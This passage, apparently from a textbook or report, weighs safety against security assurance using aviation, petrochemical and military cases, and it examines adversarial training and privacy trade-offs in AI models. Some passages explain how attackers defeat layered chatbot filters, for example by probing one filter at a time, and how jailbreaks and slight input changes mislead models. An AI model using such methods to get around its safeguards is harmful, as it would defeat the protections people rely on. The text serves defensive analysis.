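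A failed attack can be good evidence of security if the attackers were competent. Suppose a red team would break 90 per cent of dangerously weak models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, because the team fails against 90 per cent of acceptable models but only 10 per cent of weak ones. If the team would instead break 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To weigh the result, a developer has to test the red team on a model with a known weakness, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports how often its team breaks such models.

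Kaur also warns against counting the prompts in such an attack as separate trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A developer who put n = 100 into the rule of three would claim an unjustified upper bound of 3 per cent.

### Adding a second safeguard

Suppose a developer uses two filters, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the model's answer, and each misses 1 per cent of harmful cases. Out of a million harmful cases, the request filter misses 10,000. If the filters' errors are independent, the answer filter misses 1 per cent of those, so 100 cases, or 0.01 per cent of the total, get past both.

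As with the two models built by separate teams, the gain shrinks if both filters tend to miss the same cases. If the answer filter misses half of the cases that the request filter missed, 5,000 get through. If both filters miss exactly the same cases, all 10,000 do.

Even without an attacker, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate full independence, for the same reason that testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates. They think engineers can have modest confidence in it at most. An attacker adds to the problem by looking for inputs that defeat both filters. For such an input the joint miss rate is 100 per cent, so the average of 0.01 per cent is irrelevant.

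The second filter makes the search longer. Against one filter with a 1 per cent miss rate, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed. Against two independent filters with that miss rate, the chance is under 10 per cent. But if the attackers can tell which filter stopped them, they may be able to work on one at a time, which makes the search much shorter.

Nuclear engineers are more cautious about counting several layers of protection toward a safety claim. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system guarantees a safe stop if the limitation system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the safety claim rests on the shutdown system, which engineers build and check to a much higher standard. The limitation system helps mainly by making emergency shutdowns rare. The hospital could likewise treat its filters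 as a limitation system and rest its safety claim on a short piece of conventional software that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Attackers can't get around such a rule with persuasive wording, although they might still tamper with the list of maximum doses.

### How an adversary undermines a risk estimate

Tampering with that list would also invalidate the hospital's risk estimate. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) describes two ways an adversary can undermine such an estimate. It starts from the principle in British safety law that employers must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers estimate each risk, reduce it as far as the principle requires, and put a margin of uncertainty around the result. They worry most about the upper end of the margin, because the risk there may be unacceptable.

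An adversary can make the true risk much higher than the estimate. Suppose someone alters the database that the hospital's chatbot uses to look up doses. The rate of dangerous answers might rise from one in 10,000 to one in ten, while the safety case still contains the old figure and every argument that relies on it. Johnson and colleagues suggest checking design estimates against operational data, but say this isn't always feasible.

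The possibility of an attack can also widen the margin without changing the best estimate. Suppose that nobody has touched the database, but the employee who judged it secure had little training, and the hospital has no reliable record of who can edit it. One dangerous answer in 10,000 may still be the best estimate, but the hospital can't rule out a far higher rate, so its safety case is weaker even if no attack ever comes.

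Johnson and colleagues think that most technical methods for combining safety and security analysis are designed to correct the estimate and don't address the margin, which needs a different remedy. A study of possible attacks on the database may give the hospital a better estimate of the risk, but the hospital needs better training and records before it can trust the people who did the study.

### Four differences between safety and security assurance

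Johnson and colleagues think that giving a system one combined risk score hides differences between safety and security, even though engineers in both fields try to reduce risk. They examined IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, and two security standards, ISO 27005 and the Common Criteria. They found four differences, which they later use as the basis of a framework for coordinating safety and security work.

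Safety engineers accept less risk than security engineers do. They mainly aim to prevent death and injury, and their standards prescribe conservative requirements. Security engineers more often weigh a risk against the benefit of accepting it, and their standards set no universal level of acceptable risk. A company may reasonably tolerate a small chance that someone steals its sales figures if the alternative is to cut its staff off from the internet. But it can't apply the same reasoning to a chemical plant's control system merely because the weakness is in the network. Johnson and colleagues expect this difference to narrow because, as security incidents harm more people, regulators have begun to define how much security risk is acceptable.

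Safety and security engineers both want rigorous arguments, but they make them at different levels. Safety engineers can often define and restrict a system's surroundings, so they can argue about the system as a whole. An intelligent adversary makes the behaviour of a whole system harder to predict, so security engineers tend to test individual components against clearly stated assumptions. A security certificate for the hospital's login software is useful, but the hospital can't combine such certificates into a safety claim about the chatbot.

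Safety and security arguments also go out of date at different rates. A safety case takes a long time to write, and engineers expect it to remain valid until the system or its use changes in a major way. A security argument may fail overnight because someone has published a new vulnerability, even if the system hasn't changed. To cope with this, security standards group their requirements into classes that cover whole families of vulnerabilities. A safety case that relies on a security claim can fail just as suddenly, so engineers have to find out when that claim fails.

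Complexity matters to safety engineers mainly when it stops them from understanding the system. In principle, they could argue that a system with any number of components is safe if they fully understood how each one behaves. For security engineers, each extra component may give attackers another way in, even if it is a backup. The hospital's second filter, for example, reduces accidental harm, but it is also one more program that receives text from strangers, and someone has to protect it.

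Johnson and colleagues derived these differences from standards, not from a survey of failed projects, so their belief that coordination is most likely to fail at these four points is plausible but untested. The contrasts are also weaker for general-purpose AI models, because their developers can't restrict the operating environment as an aircraft maker can, and they replace models often enough that a safety case may soon be out of date. AI safety engineers therefore face some of the difficulties that security engineers have always had, even when there is no attacker.

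### Weak safeguards that still reduce accidents

The reverse error is to dismiss a safeguard as useless because an attacker can get past it. In security research, a single successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence. This is reasonable if the defence was supposed to stop attackers, but most people who trigger harmful output do so unintentionally.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot would give 200 dangerous answers a year to patients who asked in good faith, and a simple filter catches 180 of them. A security tester then finds a wording that gets past the filter every time. The filter is useless against that tester, but it still protects patients. If the hospital removed it because of the tester's report, patients would receive 180 more dangerous answers a year.

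An earlier image-recognition study, cited by Qi and colleagues, found evidence of this effect: a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a model considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption. Qi and colleagues make the same point about refusal training and filters in language models, which reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks can defeat them. An organisation that thinks only about determined adversaries may neglect such measures, many of which are easy to add. Written instructions, for example, take little effort to add but are a weak barrier to a skilled attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 still handled harmful requests better on the company's chat service, where the model's standing instructions include safety instructions, than through a direct connection with no such instructions.

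The hospital can therefore cite its simple filter in the safety case, along with the evidence from ordinary patients. In the security case, it must assume that an attacker will get past the filter, and it must show what would then stop the dangerous dose.

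## What went wrong when engineers pursued one property without the others?

Johnson and colleagues used standards, not failed projects, to work out where safety and security work is likely to diverge. Three failures from before modern AI help fill that gap: an airliner whose cockpit door kept its captain out, a petrochemical plant where hackers reached the emergency controllers, and a military aircraft whose safety case missed the danger that destroyed it. People study these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often such failures happen. Nobody can count the hijackers deterred by strong cockpit doors or the fires prevented by good safety cases. But the investigations are detailed enough to show which assumption failed in each case.

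### A door that kept out the captain

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French air accident investigators, the captain left the cockpit half an hour after take-off. Within 30 seconds the co-pilot, now alone, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Over the next ten minutes he ignored the door buzzer, the interphone, air traffic controllers and knocking. Near the end somebody struck the door violently, but it held, and the aircraft flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

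Airlines had fitted such doors to stop hijackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, international rules required cockpit doors that resist small-arms fire, grenade fragments and forced entry. On this aircraft, a crew member who wanted to enter typed a code on a keypad outside the door:

- The normal code sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The door stayed locked unless a pilot held a switch in the "unlock" position.
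- The emergency code, for use when the pilots might be unconscious, sounded the buzzer for up to 15 seconds. If no pilot touched the switch in that time, the door unlocked for five seconds.
- A pilot who moved the switch to "lock" overrode either code and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this as often as necessary.

The designers had clearly thought about safety, since the emergency code lets the cabin crew in when the pilots have collapsed. The lock position is presumably there to keep out a hijacker who has forced the code out of a flight attendant. The two provisions work together as long as everyone conscious in the cockpit wants the aircraft to land safely.

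According to BEA, the failed assumption was that the threat would come from outside the cockpit. In the United States, a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants had judged the door's safety risks small compared with the risk of a break-in, and the Federal Aviation Administration agreed. Regulators later refined the rules to cover sudden loss of cabin pressure, unconscious pilots and access after a crash, but they never fully considered an attacker who was already inside the cockpit.

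Earlier events gave some reason to consider the risk that a crew member might endanger the aircraft. BEA lists 12 events between 1980 and the Germanwings crash in which a crew member deliberately endangered the aircraft, may have done so, or had a mental disturbance that affected the flight. Seven took place before September 2001. In November 2013, 16 months before the Germanwings crash, the captain of a LAM Mozambique flight was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set to descend to the ground. The recorder picked up repeated knocking, and 33 people died.

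A medical assumption failed too. Under the "1% rule" of aviation medicine, regulators accept a risk of about 1 per cent a year that a pilot becomes incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. This reasoning fails if the second pilot is behind a locked door, or if the first pilot is conscious and trying to crash. BEA calculates that the limit for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to do this should be 0.01 per cent a year or lower, but it doubts that doctors could detect enough cases to meet it. Doctors also depend on pilots to report their own illnesses. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot two weeks before the crash, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the authorities.

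According to BEA, the co-pilot deliberately caused the crash, the medical system failed to prevent it, and the door then made a rescue impossible. In security engineering terms, the co-pilot was an insider, like the hospital employee with an administrator's password. The door's threat model did not cover him, so the lock protected him just as it would have protected an honest crew from a hijacker.

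A joint review in 2002 would have had to address the case where the only person who can open the door is the threat, but it might still have led to the same door. BEA considered a fingerprint reader outside the cockpit, a key that the departing pilot takes along, and a door placed behind the toilet so that pilots need not leave the protected area. It found that each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. Because it considered hijacking the greater risk, it recommended no change to the door.

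Two other events on BEA's list support that caution. In 1999, before airlines reinforced cockpit doors, the captain of an EgyptAir flight got back into the cockpit while his relief co-pilot was pushing the nose down, but he could not save the aircraft. In 2012, a door that always admitted the captain would have let an incoherent JetBlue captain back into the cockpit. He had left it and was trying to enter his code when passengers restrained him.

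### The two-person rule

Regulators responded to the Germanwings crash by changing cockpit staffing, not the door. Three days after the crash, the European aviation regulator, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit and keep at least two authorised people there at all times, or take equivalent measures. In practice, a flight attendant would come in while one pilot was away.

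BEA saw two benefits. The flight attendant could open the door in an emergency, and another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed thinking that is common in suicide. But BEA pointed out that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague sitting next to them, as happened in Japan in 1982 and in Morocco in 1994. The rule also lets one more person into the cockpit, who could be an attacker.

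The last objection was prominent when EASA consulted the industry in early 2016. Nearly 3,800 people and organisations replied. Individual pilots made up 86 per cent of them, so EASA also analysed a set of 268 answers with a more even mix of groups. According to EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016), 165 of these respondents did not find the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. People who thought the rule created new risks most often mentioned harm to security.

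The survey was weak evidence because it collected opinions rather than records of incidents, and EASA warned that the answers might not represent the industry. The security objection was reasonable but hypothetical. An earlier EASA task force knew of no reported incident caused by a flight attendant's presence in the cockpit, although many airlines had used the procedure before 2015.

In July 2016 EASA (2016) replaced the bulletin with one that, the Flight Safety Foundation explains, left each airline to decide based on its own risk assessment. German airlines dropped the two-person rule the following spring. Their association concluded that the rule did not increase security and created other risks (DW, *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, 2017). One of these, Associated Press (2017) reported, was the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", which might help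 an attacker waiting outside.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (18 May 2026) returned to recommending two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight, but did not make this mandatory. Countries such as the United States, China and Japan require two people, and some European airlines had adopted the policy voluntarily. EASA concluded from their experience that the policy had not introduced safety risks greater than the risk of a pilot being locked out. An EASA research project had also found that reinforced doors can themselves create safety risks, particularly when a pilot is incapacitated.

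The new bulletin is mainly about a lone pilot who collapses, not one who wants to crash. A second person is likely to be more useful in that case, since a flight attendant can let the other pilot in at once but may not be able to overpower a pilot determined to crash. To limit the security risk, the bulletin advises airlines to use cabin crew with more than 12 months' experience at the airline, train them for the task, keep them out of the pilots' seats and keep the door open as briefly as possible. An airline may do without the second person if it can demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

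### The controllers that Triton reached

In 2017 hackers gained access to the emergency controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a plant has one set of controllers that runs the process and another, known as a safety instrumented system, that monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature and shuts the process down if they become dangerous.

The designers of the safety controllers wanted to protect people from faults, including faults in the controllers themselves. Each controller, a Triconex model made by the French company Schneider Electric, had three processors that ran the same program and compared their results. If one processor broke, the other two could outvote it.

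The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant team investigated the attack, published its account in December 2017. The attackers had gained remote access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They installed malware on it, which FireEye called Triton. The malware could send the controllers new programs in the format they normally accepted. During the attack, some controllers detected that the code in their processors did not match and shut the process down safely. The plant's owner then began to investigate.

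The plant had already shut down once, in June. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the attack, later said that engineers had treated that first shutdown as an equipment fault. The mistake was understandable, since a safety controller that trips without an obvious cause usually has a fault. But it gave the attackers about two more months inside the plant's network.

The designers assumed that any new program would come from the plant's own engineers. A physical key on each controller was meant to help ensure this, since the controller accepted new programs only when the key was in the "program" position. The controllers carried out their programs very reliably, but staff at this plant had left the keys in that position, so the attackers could replace the programs.

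Reliability figures help little against such an attack. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) argue that safety calculations based on the probability of faults no longer make sense once attacks are possible, because the probability of an attack is of a different order of magnitude. They also point out that attackers can tamper with safety mechanisms, including the "voters" that compare several signals before a system acts. As with the hospital's two filters, a very low chance that both sets of controllers fail by accident offers little protection if an attacker can reach both.

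FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers' long-term aim was to be able to cause physical damage. They never caused any, and nobody was hurt. A check that compared the three processors, which the designers had included to catch faults, exposed the attackers. Attackers who loaded identical code on all three would probably have passed it, so the plant's owner could not rely on the check to expose another attack.

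Joint reviewers would have had to ask which claims in the plant's safety case would still be true if somebody could rewrite the shutdown program. That would have led them to ask who keeps the key, who checks its position, and why anyone could reach the programming computer from another network. They would also have had to decide when staff should report an unexplained shutdown to the security team as well as the maintenance team.

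After the attack, Schneider Electric told its customers to leave the key in the "program" position only while programming a controller. FireEye advised plants to separate their safety systems from other networks and to restrict and monitor the computers that can program them. These measures make it harder for engineers to adjust or diagnose the controllers remotely. In 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of an employee of a Russian research institute for his alleged part in the attack.

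### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Royal Air Force lost Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when it caught fire in mid-air without any enemy involvement. All 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, fuel leaked and an exposed hot pipe ignited it.

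Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review of the loss. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes the aircraft's safety case, which the defence company BAE Systems drew up with the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. According to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. The aircraft burned about 18 months after the work ended.

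Haddon-Cave judged that the safety case was the best opportunity to prevent the accident, but it missed the key dangers. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, says that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". If these groups did not overlap, the engineers had finished analysing fewer than a third of the hazards they had listed. The rest of the work contained many errors of fact and analysis.

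The people who compiled the Nimrod's safety case were supposed to protect its crews. Haddon-Cave found that they widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became an exercise in paperwork and ticking boxes. That assumption gave them little reason to worry about open hazards.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the fleet had never had a fire of this kind, flew about the same amount each year, and nobody knew anything else about the risk. The formula that Bloomfield and Rushby use for failure-free testing, n/(n + t), would then give a 30/35, or about 86 per cent, chance of another five years without such a fire. Nobody would accept a one-in-seven chance of losing an aircraft and its crew within five years as safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports a similar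 argument from the review, that someone looking only at past incidents could have judged the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before it broke up, or the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before it burned.

The Nimrod project had most of the outward signs of assurance: a structured document, a contractor, an independent adviser and a high price. But assurance is justified confidence, and people's confidence in the Nimrod came from its history rather than from the analysis. The safety case may even have done some harm, because without one somebody might have asked whether anyone had checked the pipes.

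A joint review of the Nimrod would have had to bring together the people who maintained the aircraft and those who judged its safety case, and ask which hazards were still open, who was responsible for closing each one, and whether the aircraft should fly in the meantime. The reviewers could also have asked what finding would have convinced them that the aircraft was unsafe. If no finding could have, the safety case was not a test of anything. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, every open hazard was a defeater that nobody had refuted or openly accepted.

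Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Ministry of Defence created the post of Defence Chief Airworthiness Engineer to better assure the whole process, from project teams to the front line. In 2010 it also set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military flying.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to change the documents. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes the "Risk Cases" he proposed, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The new name matters because calling a document a safety case encourages its writers to start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Open hazards are also harder to hide in a short document. But a team that is already sure the system is safe can tick boxes in a short document too. Haddon-Cave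 (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, attributed the accident's deeper causes to organisation and management.

### Four relations between safety and security

Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou, researchers at the French electricity company EDF, distinguish four relations between safety and security:

- Dependence: one property requires the other. An airbag is not safe if an intruder can easily set it off while the car is moving.
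- Reinforcement: a measure that serves one property also serves the other. Alice's authentication code, which she uses against Eve, also detects noise.
- Opposition: a measure that serves one property damages the other. An emergency door lets people escape from a fire, but it may also let intruders into the building.
- Independence: neither property affects the other. The life jackets under an aircraft's seats make no difference to who can enter the cockpit.

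Nigam and colleagues, who give the airbag and emergency door examples, also point out that money can be saved when one property reinforces another, since engineers who put an authentication code on every message can leave out the checksum.

Triton is a case of dependence, because the plant's shutdown controllers could protect people only while attackers were unable to reprogram them. Better security would have made the plant safer. Triton is also a modest case of reinforcement, since the comparison between the processors was a measure against faults but happened to reveal the attack.

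The Germanwings door is a case of opposition, because the features that would have stopped a hijacker also stopped the captain. More work on the lock would not have helped, so somebody had to decide which danger was greater. Such a decision can change with experience, as EASA's did twice. The distinction is useful because a design team can usually deal with dependence by doing the neglected work, whereas opposition requires someone with the authority to make a trade-off.

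The relation between security and safety also depends on the situation. A locked cockpit door protects passengers from a hijacker in the cabin, but it prevents a rescue if the pilot inside is suicidal. A team that considered only the hijacker would record that security supports safety and miss the conflict. It has to assess the relation separately for each hazard and each threat model.

Engineers do better to find conflicts early. Nigam and colleagues complain that many teams bring safety and security together only late in development, when fewer solutions are left. Research may have neglected the earliest stage too. In *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020) reviewed 95 publications on designing for both properties with formal or graphical models. Of these, 33 focused on requirements and 28 on architecture and design, but only two on planning,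 when people decide whom a system has to withstand. The cockpit door, for example, was built to withstand only people outside the cockpit. The review covers one branch of research, so its counts don't show what companies do.

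## How do safety and security measures interfere inside an AI model?

The cockpit door and the Triton controllers were separate pieces of equipment, so investigators could point to the part that failed. Engineers can rarely divide an AI model this way, because training adjusts a single set of weights that together produce everything the model does. Retraining a model to withstand attackers may therefore also make it worse at its ordinary job. Researchers have measured such side effects in image classifiers, in chatbots that refuse requests and in models trained on insecure code.

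### Training a model on attacks

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. It classified 93.8 per cent of new pictures correctly. When the researchers altered the pictures very slightly to mislead it, it classified none of them correctly.

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against such attacks. Developers attack the model while they train it, and they look for the weights that solve this problem:

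min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and E is the average over all training pictures. The formula combines the two ways of measuring harm described earlier, because developers minimise the average of each picture's worst-case loss. The worst case covers only small changes. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of 8 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

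Developers solve the problem approximately, in a loop:

1. They take a batch of training pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. They compute which way each pixel should move to increase the loss, move it a small step in that direction, and undo anything beyond the limit. They typically repeat this ten times.
3. They adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.
4. They start again with a new batch, and compute new attacks because the weights have changed.

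Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' classifier on attacked pictures from zero to 43.5 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.8 to 83.5 per cent. The training therefore improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 19 per cent of pictures. If they alter a share q, the ordinary classifier is right in 93.8(1 − q) per cent of cases and the adversarially trained one in 83.5(1 − q) + 43.5q per cent.

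A safety engineer who expects far fewer attacks would therefore choose the ordinary classifier. Yang and colleagues worry that designers of self-driving cars will reason this way, because cars mostly encounter normal street signs. A security engineer would object that one altered stop sign at a busy junction matters more than many errors on quiet roads.

More recent adversarially trained classifiers lose less accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers. The table gives figures for the one that was most accurate under attack on each set of pictures.

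| Set of pictures | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have a better design as well. On average, the 30 ImageNet classifiers had clean accuracy 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same design. The newest classifier in the comparison dates from 2024. All of them classify images, so the figures can't be applied to chatbots.

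### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used an artificial example to prove that robustness conflicts with accuracy for some data. Every item in the example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature has the value +1 or −1 and matches the class 95 per cent of the time. Each item also has many weak features, say 10,000. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1.

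A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average's sign gives the right class more than 99 per cent of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on the average because it is more accurate than the strong feature.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, but it moves the mean of the weak ones from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average gives the wrong class more than 99 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

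No classifier can have 99 per cent clean accuracy on this data and also withstand the attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5 per cent of clean cases. To err in at most 1 per cent of all clean cases, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5 per cent. After the attack, the strong feature is still right in 95 per cent of cases, but the weak features now point to the wrong class. These cases look exactly like the clean ones in which the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time and gets those cases wrong. In the other 5 per cent, all the features point to the wrong class. Its attacked accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95 per cent, or 19 per cent. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data itself.

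Yang and colleagues accept the proof but argue that real pictures are different. They measured how far each picture was from the nearest picture of another class, taking the largest difference in any pixel as the distance. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was nearly seven times the attack limit. Three other sets of pictures also had well-separated classes, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

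If pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also withstand every change smaller than r by assigning each picture to the class with the nearest genuine example. An attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays the same.

Building this classifier would require every possible picture of each class, and no training set contains them all. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists, but not that developers can find it. Yang and colleagues think the difficulty is generalisation, which means doing as well on new pictures as on training pictures. Their adversarially trained classifier withstood attacks on about 93 per cent of its training pictures but only 43.5 per cent of new ones.

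They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and is a standard way to improve generalisation. It raised both clean accuracy (from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent) and accuracy under attack (from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent) on pictures of house numbers when combined with a variant of adversarial training. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and accuracy under attack fell slightly with standard adversarial training.

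Later work mostly supports Yang and colleagues. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty and stresses the amount of training data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that improved accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. In Bunzel's comparison, the average clean accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved by only about 3.5 points. The accuracy lost to adversarial training would not have shrunk so much if it were wholly inherent.

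It may not fall to zero, though. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a record at the time, after training on 300 million synthetic images. They predict from many smaller experiments that this accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, however much data and computing power developers use. Reaching 90 per cent with present methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

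They also asked people to classify the attacked pictures, and estimated that human accuracy was also about 90 per cent. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it weakens the argument from separation. Even if genuine pictures of horses and deer are far apart, a picture close to a genuine horse may no longer look like a horse. A classifier that gives the same answer as a person would then counts as wrong on the benchmark.

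Some of the lost accuracy may not have been useful. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), models often achieve high accuracy through shortcuts, which are correlations that hold only in the conditions under which the data were collected. For example, a model might recognise a lung disease partly by the make of scanner, because the sickest patients went to one hospital. Training that discourages this shortcut would lower the model's score on data from the same hospitals but make it safer to use elsewhere.

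### Robust classifiers still differ from people

Tsipras and colleagues also found that the features robust classifiers use seem to match human perception better. If this were generally true, adversarial training would make a model safer as well as more secure. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four strong robust classifiers. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers disagree confidently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Each classifier agreed with individual people about half the time, whereas the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time.

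The design guaranteed that the four classifiers would match people's answers 50 per cent of the time on average, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed and exactly one of them matched any given answer. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers not used to generate the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. The pictures were unusual, chosen because similar classifiers disagreed about them. Even so, a car maker could not assume that a robust detector would classify what is on the road as a driver would.

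### What a robust model reveals about its training data

Adversarial training can also weaken confidentiality. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on patient records from a psychiatric clinic, a successful attack reveals whether the person was a patient there. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six methods of robust training in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* and found that all six made such attacks easier than ordinary training did.

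The reason is that adversarial training fits the model to a small region around each training example, so each example has more influence on the model. Yang and colleagues report figures that give an idea of how much this might help an attacker. Suppose an attacker has some pictures, half of them from the training set, and guesses "training set" whenever the ordinary classifier gets a picture right. The classifier is right on all of its training pictures and 93.8 per cent of new ones, so the attacker's guess is correct about 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

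An attacker targeting the adversarially trained classifier can alter each picture first and guess "training set" if the classifier withstands the change. The guess is then correct about 75 per cent of the time, though the attacker needs enough access to compute the changes. This calculation is only an illustration, but Song and colleagues also designed two attacks that exploit properties specific to robust models. They found that the leak depended on how well robustness generalised, the size of the changes allowed in training, and the model's capacity, which is roughly its number of weights.

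Later studies extended the finding. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, cites a proof that more training data reduces the leak, and experiments in which attackers could reconstruct training records more easily from robust models. More data also helps a model withstand attacks on new pictures, so it improves both confidentiality and robustness. However, a clinic with few patients may find this the hardest remedy to obtain.

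### Which conflicts are general?

Duddu and colleagues surveyed how defences against one risk affect other risks. Their survey covers security, privacy and fairness, but not safety as such. The privacy and fairness results are still relevant to security and safety, because a leak of training data is a failure of confidentiality, and a model that makes more mistakes about one group of patients may harm them. The table gives the main results for five defences.

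| Defence | Risk it is meant to reduce | Other risks it tends to reduce | Risks it tends to increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inputs altered to mislead the model | False accusations of model theft | Leaks of training data; copying of the model; uneven accuracy between classes |
| Removing unusual training records | Poisoned training data | Inputs altered to mislead the model | Leaks about the remaining records; bias against minorities |
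| Differential privacy (adding noise in training to limit the influence of any one record) | Leaks of training records | Guesses about sensitive attributes, such as race | Inputs altered to mislead the model; lower accuracy for minorities |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Discriminatory decisions | Guesses about sensitive attributes | Inputs altered to mislead the model; poisoned data; membership inference |
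| Publishing explanations of decisions | Undetected bias | None reported | Altered inputs; poisoned data; copying of the model; leaks of training data |

In their survey, Duddu and colleagues attribute most of these effects to overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits if it does better on its training data than on new data. It has memorised a record if it would probably get that record wrong without having trained on it. They link each defence and each risk to factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the amount of data or the model's capacity. They predict a conflict if a defence strengthens a factor that makes another attack easier.

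The clearest example is the conflict between adversarial training and differential privacy. Adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the training records, so an attacker has to change an input more to push it across one, but it also makes training records easier to tell from other data. Differential privacy makes them harder to tell apart but moves the boundaries closer. Adversarial training also works better with a large model, and differential privacy with a small one. A hospital therefore faces a conflict if it wants its classifier both to resist altered scans and to conceal whose scans trained it. However, one study found that carefully chosen settings can give differentially private models some robustness.

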